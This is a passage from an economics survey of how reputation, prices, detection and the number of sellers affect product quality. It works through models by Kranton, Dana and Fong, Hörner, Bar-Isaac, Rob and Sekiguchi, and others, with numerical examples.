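Economists disagree about whether a low price is a bad sign when sellers differ in the quality they offer. *High and Declining Prices Signal Product Quality* (1991) argues that it is, at least for new products. A high price loses sales, and each lost sale hurts a low-quality seller more because its lower costs give it a larger margin. With the costs in the running example, suppose that raising the price from 6 to 8 loses a seller 40 percent of its sales. For each unit originally sold, a high-quality seller's profit rises from 2 to 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, while a low-quality seller's falls from 4 to 0.6 × 6 = 3.6. Only the high-quality seller gains by charging 8, so buyers can take the price as evidence of quality. As more buyers learn the product's quality in other ways, the seller has less need to prove it and the price comes down.

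In Gale and Rosenthal's *Price and Quality Cycles for Experience Goods* (1994), prices move in the opposite direction. A firm begins by selling high quality at a low price, then raises the price, and finally cuts quality while keeping the price high. Buyers know that every firm plans to exploit them eventually, but they stay until they have direct evidence that theirs has started. A firm charging a low price is therefore still building its reputation, while one charging a high price may already have cut quality.

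Vanin (2009), in *Competition, Reputation and Compliance*, likewise finds that low and rising prices can keep sellers to their promises in a market with few sellers, if buyers care enough about high quality. The running example shows how this could work. At a price of 2, a maker of low-quality goods earns nothing, while a maker of high-quality goods loses 2 on each unit, which makes sense only if it expects to stay in the market and charge more later. In Paul Milgrom and John Roberts's 1986 model, as *Imperfect Competition and Quality Signaling* recounts, either a high or a low price can signal high quality, and in some cases the signal requires both price and advertising.

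These results are less contradictory than they look, because a price is informative only if a seller of low-quality goods would not want to charge it. A cheat would willingly charge Kranton's discount price of 4.40, making 2.40 a unit, so buyers cannot judge the offer from the price alone. They also need some idea of whether the price will go back up and whether the new customers will stay.

Real buyers seldom know enough to infer a seller's margin from its price. Klein and Leffler point out that a firm that charges more than another may have a larger margin to protect or may just be less efficient. By the same reasoning, a cheap seller may have a thin margin or low costs. Buyers probably judge a low price by its circumstances instead. Few people doubt the quality of a familiar washing powder when it is on offer, since they have seen such offers come and go. They are more likely to doubt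 a roofer who quotes half what the others do, and with better reason, because he may never work for them again.

### Guilds

If customers cannot keep prices high enough to make honesty profitable, sellers may need an organization that can. Kranton gives the example of craft guilds in medieval Europe. Everyone who practised a trade in a town belonged to the trade's guild, which both policed quality and restricted competition.

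The guilds' quality rules show how inventively some sellers cheated. German butchers' guilds forbade members to put worm-eaten meat in sausages, add flour to lard, or pump water into an animal's lungs and belly to make it heavier. Florentine textile guilds banned mixing linen thread with wool. Some rules covered faults a buyer might discover only after long use, such as too much lead in pewter. Guilds inspected workshops without warning, heard customers' complaints and, in extreme cases, expelled offenders.

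Guilds also made newcomers serve an apprenticeship with an existing member, limited how many apprentices and servants a workshop could have, banned work after nightfall and required long holidays. Gustafsson (1987) argues that guilds existed mainly to guarantee minimum quality and stable incomes. Kranton adds a reason they might have needed to do both. Buyers can learn from inspection who has cheated, but well-informed buyers are not enough to keep sellers honest if price competition removes the premium.

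The limits on output fit Kranton's model better than the limits on entry do. Keeping newcomers out would not stop two established masters from undercutting each other, and in her model two sellers are enough to destroy the premium. But a master who could not expand his workshop had little to gain from cutting his price. If each seller in the running example could make only half a unit per period, cutting the price to 4.40 would win no extra sales and lose the seller 0.05. She notes that the cost of expanding has a similar effect. The discount in the example raised the seller's total profit by 0.55, so it would not be worth offering if the capacity to serve the extra customers cost more than that.

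But a guild that cared only about its members' incomes would also have restricted output, and would have had good reason to say it was protecting quality. Restricting output raises prices whether or not buyers can easily judge quality, so it would work for plain wooden stools as well as for sausages. Stricter limits in trades where faults were harder to see would be better evidence for Kranton's explanation, but her examples include no such comparison.

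Members may also have policed one another because they shared a reputation. Kranton quotes an account of fourteenth-century Fez, in Morocco, where craftsmen protested against any colleague who sold bad work, since his dishonour might affect them. Many guilds there displayed defective goods on a pillory with the maker's name, after which he had little choice but to leave the city. A shared reputation gives honest craftsmen a reason to punish cheats even if nobody cuts prices. The pillory also shows that guilds could impose penalties much worse than a loss of customers, which would reduce the premium needed to keep members honest. But expulsion is a serious threat only if membership is worth having, so the restrictions that raised members' incomes may have made the inspections more effective.

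The closest thing to a test comes from places where guilds overlapped. Kranton cites Stella Kramer's history of English guilds, which describes disputes over who had the right to make particular goods. Both guilds and customers complained that competition between members of rival guilds led to shoddy work and fraud, and governments often responded by setting boundaries between trades. This is what the model predicts. However, the guilds had an interest in accusing their rivals. The customers' complaints are harder to dismiss, but quality could also have fallen simply because it was unclear whose inspectors were responsible.

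Kranton's modern examples raise similar difficulties. Until the 1870s anyone in the United States could practise medicine. After the American Medical Association gained control of licensing, the number of doctors fell, their average real income more than doubled in the early twentieth century, and the quality of treatment improved greatly. But licensing worked by removing quacks, whom patients could not tell from competent doctors, whereas the undercutter in Kranton's model is a seller whose honest record everyone knows.

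Atkeson, Hellwig and Ordoñez (2011), in *Optimal Regulation in the Presence of Reputation Concerns*, study a problem closer to that of the quacks. Firms enter freely, and each decides once, unseen by buyers, whether to make an investment that allows it to produce high quality. No firm invests unless buyers can learn which firms did. When they can, some entrants invest, and simple regulation can strengthen this incentive and raise welfare. Regulation may therefore improve quality even where undercutting is not a problem.

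Studies of competition in other trades have found mixed results. Kranton cites one in which advertising lowered both the price and the quality of American optometrists' services, and another that links airlines' profits to their safety. But she also reports that competition in routine legal work in the United Kingdom reduced prices and left customers more satisfied.

She also does not claim that protecting sellers from competition is harmless. In her model, every buyer takes one unit per period at any price up to a limit, so a higher price within that limit only moves money from buyers to sellers. Where people buy less as prices rise, some go without goods they value at more than the cost of making them. That loss must be weighed against the gain in quality, and it grows if sellers use their protection to charge more than p*.

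## How the number of sellers changes the outcome

Sellers who keep prices high only because each fears a price war should find this easier when there are few of them. Dana and Fong (2011), in *Product quality, reputation, and market structure*, apply this idea to quality, using a model in which firms choose price and quality at the same time and buyers learn the quality only after use. A few sellers can sometimes sustain high quality in conditions where a monopolist or sellers in a competitive market would produce only low quality. The quality a market can sustain therefore rises and then falls as the number of sellers grows. A seller in a small group has more to lose from cheating, because it would lose its reputation and also end the tacit collusion that kept prices high.

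In *Collusion and turnover in experience goods markets*, Monte, Riahi and Robalino (2019) describe the threat behind this result, which is that every firm cuts quality and sells at cost after any instance of bad quality. They add that two sellers can sustain high quality over a wider range of discount factors than one seller or three or more can.

The running example can show where the advantage of a small group comes from, although its numbers and details are not Dana and Fong's.

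### Why one seller does no better than many

A lone seller that buyers trust can charge 10, the most they will pay for high quality, and earn 6 per period. If it cheats, it earns 8 once. Buyers then expect low quality, but they have no other seller to buy from and will still pay up to 4, so the seller earns 2 in each later period.

Cheating therefore gains the monopolist 2 today and costs it 6 − 2 = 4 in every later period. A profit of 1 in every later period is worth δ/(1 − δ) today, so the monopolist stays honest if

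4δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2,

which means that δ must be at least 1/3.

Honesty also requires a δ of at least 1/3 when sellers compete. A competitive seller earns nothing after being caught, which should make it more careful, but it can charge no more than 8 for high quality because buyers can get low quality elsewhere at 2.

Rasmusen proves in *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding* that high quality is possible under monopoly exactly when it is possible under competition, and not just with the numbers in this example. High quality creates a gain of 6 here, but low quality would create 2 of that anyway. A monopolist still earns that 2 after it is caught cheating, while competitive sellers have to leave it to buyers from the start. In both cases, only the remaining 4 can give sellers a reason to be honest.

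A monopolist needs a higher price than competitive sellers to stay honest, because it would still earn a comfortable profit after losing its reputation. With δ at 0.9, it needs at least 6.22, compared with 4.22 for competitive sellers. This makes no practical difference, because a monopolist would charge 10 anyway.

### A few sellers who avoid a price war

Now suppose a few sellers all charge the same high price for high quality, and each expects any cheating or undercutting to start a price war. In that war, every seller offers low quality at a price of 2 and makes no profit.

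These sellers can charge up to 10, because none of them offers the cheap low-quality unit that limits the competitive price to 8. A cheat also has no profit of 2 to fall back on. The whole 6 is at risk, so the condition becomes

6δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2,

and δ need only be 1/4. Colluding sellers combine the monopolist's high price with the competitive seller's empty future.

When δ is between 1/4 and 1/3, high quality depends on collusion. If δ is 0.3, for example, the quality-assuring price is 4 + (0.7/0.3) × 2, or 8.67. Competitive sellers cannot charge that much, and a monopolist would cheat even at 10. Two sellers can both charge 8.67 and stay honest if neither prefers to undercut the other.

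At a price of 8.67, a buyer gains 1.33. A seller can undercut by offering low quality at just under 2.67, which leaves the buyer slightly more than 1.33. It then wins the whole market and earns about 0.67, but it can do this only once before the price war starts. If it had stayed honest, it would have earned its share of 4.67 in every period, which is worth 6.67/n when there are n equal sellers. With two sellers that is 3.33, far more than the gain from undercutting. With ten it is 0.67, exactly equal to that gain, and with 11 it is 0.61, so someone will undercut. At this discount factor, two to ten sellers can sustain high quality, but one or 11 cannot.

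Charging more than 8.67 makes the group less stable. At a price of 10, buyers gain nothing, so an undercutter could sell low quality at nearly 4 and earn 2. The group could then be stable with at most four sellers.

If one of five sellers cheats, its own interest is enough to start the price war that leads to the collapse, even though the other four would surely rather divide its customers and go on charging 8.67. The cheat has no reputation left to protect, and it can profitably offer low quality at 2.66 in every period. The others would lose all their buyers unless they cut their own prices to about 8.66, and a long contest would push them towards 8. At any price below 8.67 they too would do better to cheat, and buyers know it.

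This result depends on keeping outsiders away, because anyone who can make the low-quality good could enter at 2.66 and break up the group. Collusion of this kind therefore needs a barrier, such as a licence or an expensive factory, that excludes makers of low-quality goods as well as makers of high-quality ones.

Buyers are also worse off than they would be in a price war over low quality. They gain 1.33 per unit at a price of 8.67, compared with 2 in the price war. The total gain rises from 2 to 6, but sellers take all of the increase and a little more. In this example, buyers always lose when sustaining quality requires collusion, because competitive sellers fail to sustain it exactly when the necessary price would leave buyers with less than cheap, low-quality goods would. Dana and Fong's upside-down U describes the quality a market can achieve, and a competition authority that cared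 only about buyers might reasonably prefer the price war. It would have less reason to do so if low quality also harmed third parties.

### What buyers make of a price cut

So far, buyers have taken any price cut as a sign of low quality, as they do in the models of Allen and Rasmusen, so a seller that undercuts the group has had to sell its goods as low quality.

When sellers collude, buyers are right to suspect that a seller that cuts its price will also cut quality. The price cut sets off a price war, which leaves the seller no future profit to protect by keeping quality high. In Kranton's model, buyers can believe a discount because the seller can later return to a profitable price and keep its new customers, but here the price war prevents that.

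Buyers would have to know a lot about the trade to reason this way. Suppose instead that they trust a seller that charges 9.99 while its rival charges 10. That seller can win the whole market, deliver low quality and earn almost 8. If it stays honest, it earns half of 6 in every period, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. Honesty is therefore more profitable only if δ is at least 0.625. This minimum rises quickly with the number of sellers, because each seller has a smaller share to lose but could still win the whole market.

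| Number of sellers | Lowest δ if buyers distrust price cuts | Lowest δ if buyers trust the price cutter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.96 |

The middle column has the upside-down U, with two, three and four sellers doing equally well. The U disappears in the last column, where a monopolist needs the least patience and every additional seller makes high quality harder to sustain. Even with δ at 0.9, no more than seven sellers could sustain it.

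Buyers' distrust also keeps prices high. When quality is hidden and δ is 0.3, two sellers can charge 8.67, because buyers turn down a small discount. If buyers could see quality before paying, the same two sellers would compete the price down to 4, and buyers would gain 6. With visible quality, two sellers could keep the price at 10 only if δ were at least 1/2, since either could take the whole profit of 6 for one period by charging slightly less.

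The last column probably fits markets with regular special offers, such as washing powder, and the middle column fits markets where prices rarely change.

### Customers who can leave

Having a rival might improve quality through collusion, but also by giving customers somewhere else to go. This gives them leverage over a seller that a monopolist's customers lack, and that leverage matters more when quality depends partly on luck.

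A permanent price war after the first bad unit works poorly in such a market, because even honest sellers sometimes produce bad units, so the war would eventually start without any cheating. Monte and colleagues study a milder arrangement for two firms, in which buyers stay with one firm until it has delivered bad quality a certain number of times and then move to the other.

In their main example, buyers value a good unit at 1 and a bad one at 0. Effort raises the chance of a good unit from 1/4 to 3/4. Suppose effort costs 0.35, which is within the range they consider. The expected gain per period is 0.75 − 0.35 = 0.40 with effort and 0.25 without it, so effort is worthwhile.

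A monopolist will nevertheless never make the effort. Effort raises the chance of a good unit by 0.5, so it is worthwhile only if a bad unit costs the firm at least 0.35/0.5 = 0.70 in later profit. But a firm that makes the effort still produces a bad unit a quarter of the time, so these losses would average 0.175 a period. That would leave it at most 0.225, less than the 0.25 it can earn without effort.

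With two firms, the unlucky one suffers the same penalty, but its customers move to the other firm, so together the firms still earn the full 0.40. If buyers switch after every bad unit, the arrangement works in this example when δ is at least about 0.93. The firm without customers must wait until its rival produces a bad unit, and only the threat of a price war stops it from offering a discount to win them back sooner. Competition on quality therefore depends on the firms not competing on price.

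*Reputation and Competition* (Hörner, 2002) gives an argument for having competing sellers that does not rely on collusion. In its model, some firms can choose how much effort to make, while others are inept and never make any. Buyers can tell them apart only by their results, which depend partly on luck.

Bengt Holmström argued that a monopolist's effort would not last. Suppose a hard-working firm succeeds 90 percent of the time when it tries, an inept firm succeeds 50 percent of the time, and buyers at first think the two equally likely. After ten straight successes, buyers are 99.7 percent sure that the firm is hard-working. A failure then lowers this only to 98.6 percent. If buyers expect hard-working firms always to try, they now give the next unit an 89.4 percent chance of being good, compared with 89.9 percent before the failure. The price they will pay hardly changes, so the firm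 loses almost nothing by not trying for one period. Buyers who realize this will not believe that it always tries.

When customers have a choice of firms, each only has to judge whether her firm is as good as the others. If another firm at the same price has never failed, even a fall from 99.7 to 98.6 percent is reason enough to switch. Since any buyer can switch in any period, no group of buyers can be left with worse prospects than the rest. Hörner proves that, when all firms charge the same price and the hard-working ones always try, only firms that have never had a bad result stay in business. A firm therefore loses all its customers after a single failure, which is the strongest incentive buyers could give it.

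Buyers punish the firm without meaning to, because each is only looking after her own interests. This answers the objection that buyers have no reason to punish a firm they still believe to be good.

The system is also harsh on firms that have done nothing wrong. At a success rate of 90 percent per period, more than half of the hard-working firms would be gone after seven periods. Hörner mentions other equilibria in which customers forgive a bad result if the firm lowers its price enough, which seems closer to how people treat a restaurant they have enjoyed for years.

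In the fuller version of the model, firms with longer records charge more. A firm with a shorter record could raise its price to pass as one of them, but its existing customers would leave, and buyers would see that it had lost them. Small price cuts attract nobody, because buyers expect them to lead to low effort. Hörner argues that this belief is justified when prices are already so low that any further cut would remove the incentive to work. Because his market contains a great many small firms, the model shows why having rivals is better than having none, but not whether ten rivals are better than two.

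### When a new rival helps

Bar-Isaac (2004) models the effect of the number of sellers in *Imperfect competition and commitment*. In each period, one firm chooses between making a high-quality product and a cheaper low-quality one, while its n rivals always make high quality. Buyers never forget that a firm has sold low quality, but the firm can stay in business and sell at a lower price. Firms choose how much to produce, and the market then sets the prices.

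A firm stays honest if cheating would save it less today than it would lose in future profit. Adding a rival reduces the saving, because the firm sells less, and also reduces the profit the firm would earn after losing its reputation. Both changes make cheating less attractive. But the rival also reduces the profit from staying honest, which makes honesty less attractive. Whether the firm becomes more likely to cheat depends on which of these three amounts falls fastest.

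In one of Bar-Isaac's examples, low quality is nearly as good as high quality, and a firm's promise of high quality is credible only if it has between three and about 23 rivals. With two rivals, a firm that has lost its reputation still earns 94 percent as much per period as an honest one, so the loss is too small to deter cheating. With 14 rivals, it earns 81 percent as much. Beyond about 23, an honest firm's profit is so small that the saving from cheating outweighs it.

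A firm may therefore want more competition. In another example, a firm can make a credible promise with four rivals but not with three, and it earns about 3 percent more as an honest firm with four rivals than as a distrusted one with three. Bar-Isaac suggests that a consulting firm might let some of its partners leave to start their own firms, or that a manufacturer might license its specialist knowledge.

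Making the products more alike can have the same effect. A disgraced firm keeps many of its customers if they regard its product as unlike any other, but loses them if a rival sells a close substitute. Greater similarity does not always move the outcome in the same direction. With five rivals and one particular set of costs, the promise is credible when the products are unrelated, fails when they are slightly similar, becomes credible again as they grow more alike, and fails at all higher levels of similarity.

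Bar-Isaac wanted to prove that competition *can* help, and these examples do so, but they depend on small differences. In the example with 23 rivals, the advantage of honesty over cheating is always less than half a percent of the value of an honest firm's profits, so a small change in costs would remove the effect. When all the firms are free to cheat, he can show a similar pattern only by giving them an extra reason to be honest, such as pride in their work. He also assumes that firms don't collude and that buyers infer nothing about quality from how much a firm offers for sale.

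*Competition, Reputation and Cheating* (Vanin, 2009) reaches a less favourable result about similar products. In the model, firms pay to enter and choose their quality once, as a restaurant does when it hires a chef. They then sell in two rounds. Buyers cannot judge quality in the first round, but by the second they know which firms cheated and refuse to buy from them.

Repeat sales in this model earn too little to cover the introductory losses that would prove a firm's honesty. Some firms therefore enter with low quality, charge the same as everyone else, and leave when they are found out. On average, buyers judge quality correctly. They know some firms are cheats, so they pay less in the first round, and prices rise once the cheats have left.

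When products are closer substitutes, price competition reduces every firm's profit. Honest firms lose more because they face that competition twice, while cheats face it only once. Fewer firms therefore choose to be honest, and average quality in the first round falls. The number of firms has no such clear effect, because each new firm of one kind makes the other kind relatively more profitable.

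Vanin and Bar-Isaac disagree because they make different assumptions about what happens to a firm after it is caught. In Bar-Isaac's model, the firm survives, so closer rivals can reduce its later earnings and strengthen the deterrent. In Vanin's, it earns nothing regardless of competition, so closer rivals can only reduce the reward for honesty. Bar-Isaac points out that Kranton's model leaves out the benefit of competition for the same reason.

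The same is true of the running example. Suppose buyers valued low quality at only 2, its cost of production. A monopolist caught cheating would then earn nothing, and competitive sellers could charge up to 10, because a low-quality unit at 2 would give buyers no gain. One seller, a few colluding sellers and many competitive sellers would all need a δ of 1/4. A small group has an advantage only because sellers caught cheating can still sell low-quality units that buyers value above cost.

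A first rival is most useful where poor quality still sells well. A town's only garage may do shoddy work for years because its customers need their cars, and a second garage would change that by giving them somewhere else to go. A rival adds little in the case of parachutes, because people would stop buying from a maker known for bad ones even if it were the only seller.

### Profit from one product as security for another

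A monopolist often earns far more than is needed to keep it honest. Rasmusen shows that it can use the excess to make its promises about a different product believable, an advantage that the comparison of single markets leaves out.

In the running example with δ at 1/4, sellers in a competitive market offer only low quality, at a price of 2. Suppose a firm has a monopoly on another product and earns 9 a period by being honest. It could save 2 by cheating once, but nobody would buy the product again. At this discount factor, a profit of 9 in every later period is worth 3 today, which is more than the 2 it would save, so the firm stays honest.

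The firm now offers high quality in the running example's market at a price of 7, under the same brand. If buyers who are cheated on either product stop trusting both, its best way to cheat is on both at once. That would save it 2 + 2 = 4 but lose it 9 + 3 = 12 in every later period, a loss worth 4 today. Honesty therefore just pays at a price of 7, well below the 10 that an ordinary seller would need.

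The firm can charge more than 7. If it charges just under 8, buyers still slightly prefer its product to low quality at 2, so the firm takes the whole market. Buyers are no worse off, and the total gain per unit rises from 2 to 6, though an outsider who saw a competitive market with a price of 2 become a monopoly with a price of nearly 8 might well suspect anticompetitive conduct. If a second firm with a similar monopoly of its own also enters, competition between the two lowers the price to 7, and buyers gain 3 instead of 2.

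The arrangement costs the monopolist nothing, because it still charges the full monopoly price for its first product and only puts that profit at risk. Buyers can still buy either product without the other, unlike in the tied sales that competition authorities usually worry about.

Competitive firms cannot use the premium on one product to make a promise about another believable. The premium on each product is just enough to keep the firm honest about that product. If a firm charged more for one product to support its promise about another, a rival would sell the first product at the ordinary premium and take the firm's customers.

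The argument holds only if buyers connect the two products. Companies evidently hope they do. Virgin, for example, has used one name for records, an airline and vodka. Rasmusen cites a study by Swaminathan and colleagues in which a grocery company's new product failed under an established brand name, and customers who had been buying the older product then bought less of it. That supports the idea that disappointment with one product spreads to another, at least between foods. It may not spread between products as different as vodka and air travel.

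### Four effects of adding a seller

The models differ mainly in which effects of competition they include. The first rival changes the outcome more than later ones do, because it gives customers another seller to switch to.

| Channel | Effect of a first rival on the incentive to keep quality high | Effect of further rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Margin on honest sales | Weakens it, unless the two sellers collude | Weaken it further as the price approaches cost |
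| Market share at stake | Strengthens it, because a cheat's customers can leave | Little effect at a given price, since a smaller seller also saves less by cheating |
| Profit after being caught | Strengthens it, by reducing that profit (from 2 to 0 in the running example) | Strengthen it only if a disgraced seller still earns something |
| Ease of collusion | Strengthens it, because a price war becomes possible | Weaken it, because each seller has a smaller share to lose and the same market to win |

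## When bad quality is hard to see or to trace

In the simplest models of reputation, buyers learn of any cheating by the next period. In practice, defects may take years to appear, and buyers who notice one may not know whose product caused it. The detection probability, d, is the chance that buyers notice low quality sold in one period and trace it to its seller. If buyers notice half of all bad units and can trace a tenth of those, d is 5 percent.

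A seller that cheats for one period still saves c_H − c_L on each unit, but it now loses its future profit only with probability d. An honest seller's profit from the next period onwards is worth δ(p − c_H)/(1 − δ) today, so honesty pays if

dδ(p − c_H)/(1 − δ) ≥ c_H − c_L.

Solving for p gives the quality-assuring price:

p* = c_H + ((1 − δ)/(δd))(c_H − c_L).

The reputation premium is the earlier one divided by d, so a seller that buyers catch half the time needs twice the premium. A seller that plans to go on cheating until someone catches it faces exactly the same condition. In the running example, with δ at 0.9, the figures are:

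| Detection probability | Premium needed | p* | What buyers choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.22 | 4.22 | High quality |
| 50% | 0.44 | 4.44 | High quality |
| 10% | 2.22 | 6.22 | High quality |
| 5.6% | 4.00 | 8.00 | Either |
| 5% | 4.44 | 8.44 | Low quality at 2 |

Since buyers will pay no more than 8, the premium cannot exceed 4, and reputation fails when the detection probability is below 0.22/4, or about 5.6 percent. The threshold is lower for more patient sellers, falling to 2.6 percent when δ is 0.95.

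A monopolist faces the same 5.6 percent threshold because it also has only 4 a period to lose. A few colluding sellers who charge 10 have 6 a period to lose, which lowers the threshold to 3.7 percent.

Late discovery also weakens the incentive not to cheat, even when discovery is certain. If buyers always find out after five years, a seller can cheat for all five before it loses any customers. The seller then needs a premium of 1.39, the same as for a good that people replace every five years, and about the same as if buyers caught it 16 percent of the time.

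### Rare disasters

Skimping on safety often has no visible effect until an accident happens. The probability of detecting it in any period is then roughly the extra accident risk it creates in that period, which may be very small.

Suppose the low-quality unit in the running example is as good as the high-quality one, except for a 5 percent chance of an accident that costs its buyer 120. Its average value is still 10 − 0.05 × 120 = 4. A safe unit costs only 2 more to make and saves the buyer an expected loss of 6. Yet with δ at 0.9, no price that buyers would pay can keep the seller honest, because cheating goes undetected 19 times out of 20.

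A worse accident makes buyers willing to pay more for safety. If an accident cost buyers 160, the unsafe unit would be worth only 2, which is what it costs to make, and they would pay up to 10 for a safe one, enough to cover the premium of 4.44.

But buyers will never pay more than 10, however bad the accident, so the premium cannot exceed 6. If the extra risk is below 3.7 percent, reputation alone cannot make the seller careful, because the seller can lose no more than its future profits, no matter how large the harm to buyers is.

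Customers do react to disasters. *Product Quality, Reputation and Turnover* (Rob and Sekiguchi, 2001) cites the scandal over Firestone's tyres in 2000, after which the company decided to dismiss a quarter of the workers at one plant and stop production at another for more than a month. It also cites research showing that passengers switch to other airlines after a crash. But a careless seller may never face such a reaction. If its carelessness adds a 5 percent risk of an accident each year, it has a 60 percent chance of going ten years without one, and during that time its record looks the same as a careful seller's. An audit that finds the neglected maintenance before an accident would directly raise the detection probability.

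### When honest sellers have bad luck

Rob and Sekiguchi also give the example of Tylenol, a painkiller. In 1982 someone poisoned capsules of the drug in shops. Tylenol's maker, Johnson & Johnson, lost a significant share of the market and handed out $2.50 coupons, although the poisoning happened after the company had shipped the capsules.

Such false alarms make honesty less valuable. Let f be the chance that an honest seller has a bad result in any period, and suppose that buyers permanently leave any seller that has one. A premium of m per period is then worth m/(1 − δ(1 − f)), because the seller may lose it through bad luck. Cheating raises the chance of a bad result from f to d, so it adds only d − f to a risk that the seller already runs. The premium needed becomes

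((1 − δ)/δ + f)(c_H − c_L)/(d − f).

With δ at 0.9 and d at 50 percent, the premium in the running example is 0.44 if there are no false alarms and 1.06 if an honest seller has a bad result 10 percent of the time. With the same rate of false alarms, the premium would still be 0.50 even if sellers were so patient that δ was almost 1. With δ back at 0.9, if cheats had bad results 20 percent of the time and honest sellers 10 percent, the premium would be 4.22, which is more than buyers will pay.

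Buyers can reduce false alarms by leaving only after very bad results, but then they also miss more cheating. Cai and Obara discuss a further problem in *Firm Reputation and Horizontal Integration*. If the threat of leaving works, the firm never cheats, so everyone knows that a bad result was bad luck. The firm and its buyers would then both gain by carrying on as before, but if they always did so, the firm would have no reason to be honest.

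Cai and Obara find that a steep discount can punish a sufficiently patient firm for a bad result without wasting the gains from trade. The firm keeps its quality high but sells at the discount until its results are good enough. They suggest that airlines do something similar when they cut fares after a crash and then gradually raise them again.

### Two firms that take turns

In Rob and Sekiguchi's model, as in Monte and colleagues', buyers can punish one firm by moving to the other. Each firm chooses how much to invest in quality in every period, but its quality also depends on luck. All the buyers use the same firm as long as its quality stays above the lowest level they tolerate. If it falls below that level, they all move to the rival and stay there under the same rule.

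Buyers correctly expect the leading firm to invest and its rival not to. The leader invests to keep its customers, while a rival with no customers has nothing to gain by investing. When the two firms switch positions, they also switch investment plans, even though neither firm's ability has changed.

The idle firm cannot win buyers back with a low price. The leader charges exactly what its extra quality is worth, so the idle firm would have to sell below cost to attract anyone. This arrangement therefore doesn't need the threat of a price war to prevent discounts, unlike the two-firm arrangement of Monte and colleagues.

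In the running example, the leader would charge 8 and earn 4 a period, since buyers expect only low quality from its rival. Suppose again that an honest leader has a bad result 10 percent of the time and a cheating one 50 percent, and that buyers switch only after a bad result. With δ at 0.9, leading is worth 27.1 and being idle is worth 12.9. Cheating saves the leader 2 today but raises the chance of losing 14.3 next period by 40 percentage points, an expected loss of about 5.1 in today's money.

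The leader therefore stays honest but still loses its place once every ten periods on average. Its sales then disappear, and the company loses more than half its value. No firm has cheated in this equilibrium, so losing the lead is poor evidence of how a firm behaved, even though an outsider might reasonably take it as punishment for cheating.

Patience strengthens the incentive only up to a point, because an idle firm can expect to lead again. In this example, the difference between leading and being idle never exceeds 20, even if δ is almost 1. Rob and Sekiguchi prove that, for a broad class of random variation in quality, investment always stays below the efficient level, however patient the firms are. In one of their examples, investment exceeds the minimum by less than a quarter of the efficient amount. They consider only simple rules for switching, and more complicated ones might do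 better.

Stricter buyers do not always get better quality. If firms are patient and buyers already demand a lot, raising the standard further can reduce investment, because a little extra effort then does less to improve a firm's chance of meeting the standard. Raising the standard can increase investment when buyers would otherwise tolerate almost anything.

### Why larger firms may do better, and when they do not

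Cai and Obara ask whether firms can reduce false alarms by merging. Their firms operate in separate markets, so a merger does not remove a competitor. Customers in every market see a noisy measure of quality for each market, and they all abandon the merged firm if the average of its measures falls too low.

A merger has three effects on the incentive to be honest:

- The firm has more to lose, because skimping in one market can cost it its customers in all of them.
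- The average over several markets is less noisy than the result in one, so customers can judge the firm more accurately.
- The firm can skimp in just one market, which lowers the average only slightly and is therefore harder to detect.

In an example using Cai and Obara's equations, two firms in different towns each earn 4 a period by being honest and can save 2 by cheating. Each town's quality score follows a bell curve, and cheating lowers its average by one standard deviation. Luck is independent across the towns. If customers could see effort directly, a δ of 1/3 would be enough to keep the firms honest. With noisy scores, separate firms need a δ of at least 0.65, and a merged firm needs 0.56.

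The table shows the chance that an honest firm loses its customers in any given period if customers are as lenient as they can be without giving the firm an incentive to cheat.

| δ | Two separate firms (chance for each) | One merged firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Cannot sustain high quality | 11.4% |
| 0.70 | 7.2% | 4.6% |
| 0.90 | 0.59% | 0.59% |
| 0.98 | 0.050% | 0.063% |

The merger helps impatient firms and slightly harms very patient ones. A patient firm has so much to lose that customers need to punish only extremely bad results. Skimping in one of two towns hardly changes the chance of an extremely bad average across both, so customers of the merged firm have to be a little less lenient.

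Cai and Obara prove that separate firms do better when they are patient enough, when cheating saves little compared with the profit from honesty, or when customers' experiences of the same quality vary little. In the last case, most of the noise comes from a production process that all the branches share, so averaging over branches does not remove it.

Their theory, like Klein and Leffler's, may help explain why chains are common in businesses that serve travellers, such as hotels and car rental. They cite Jin and Leslie's study of restaurant hygiene, which found more chains in tourist areas. It also found that belonging to a chain improved hygiene less in regions where independent restaurants were already fairly clean. This fits the prediction that size helps most where small firms struggle to keep a reputation. But tourists may also choose chains simply because they recognize them.

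### Sellers who share a name

A merged firm controls quality in all its branches, whereas independent sellers who share a name each control only their own. In *Collective Brand Reputation*, Nocke and Strausz find that pooling results across markets gives buyers more information about a company present in all of them, but encourages local businesses to free-ride on each other's efforts.

Some sellers have to share a name. McQuade, Salant and Winfree (2009), in *Markets with Untraceable Goods of Unknown Quality*, give the example of Washington apples, whose buyers do not know which orchard grew them. Tomatoes may also become untraceable to their growers when a processor washes everyone's crop together. AI developers could face a milder version of this problem if customers cannot tell whose models are safer. Economists call buyers' shared expectation about such a group of sellers its collective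 reputation.

Suppose buyers in the running example know the average quality on sale but not who made any particular unit, and the price moves with the average. If one of n equal sellers switches from low to high quality, the average unit becomes worth 6/n more to buyers, and the price rises by that amount. The seller's cost per unit rises by 2, so switching pays only if n is at most 3. With four sellers, the price rises by only 1.50. Better quality would still be worth three times what it costs, but three quarters of the benefit would go to the other sellers.

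McQuade and colleagues obtain the same result when sellers can choose any level of quality. With n sellers, each improves its product until the cost of a further improvement equals 1/n of what buyers would pay for it if everyone improved. If the cost of quality rises with its square and buyers value each improvement equally, two sellers each choose half the quality a single seller would, and ten each choose a tenth. Concentration therefore raises quality here even without collusion, because a seller with a larger market share bears more of the damage it does to the shared reputation.

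Buyers could restore the full incentive by abandoning the whole group after a single bad unit. A seller that cheated would then lose all its future profit, just as if buyers had traced the unit to it. But one honest mistake would also cost every other seller in the group its future profit. Suppose buyers notice all cheating and each honest seller has a 1 percent chance of a bad result per period. With δ at 0.9, a seller with its own name needs a premium of 0.24. A hundred sellers under one name would need 4.07, more than buyers will pay, because in most periods at least one of them would have a bad result.

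### Quality against quantity

Fewer sellers may make better goods, but they also tend to produce less. Fleckinger (2007), in *Collective Reputation and Market Structure*, studies this trade-off in a model where sellers choose both quality and quantity and buyers know only the average quality. As the number of sellers grows, output rises and quality falls until it reaches the legal minimum. Total welfare, the combined gain of buyers and sellers, is highest with either a single seller or a very large number.

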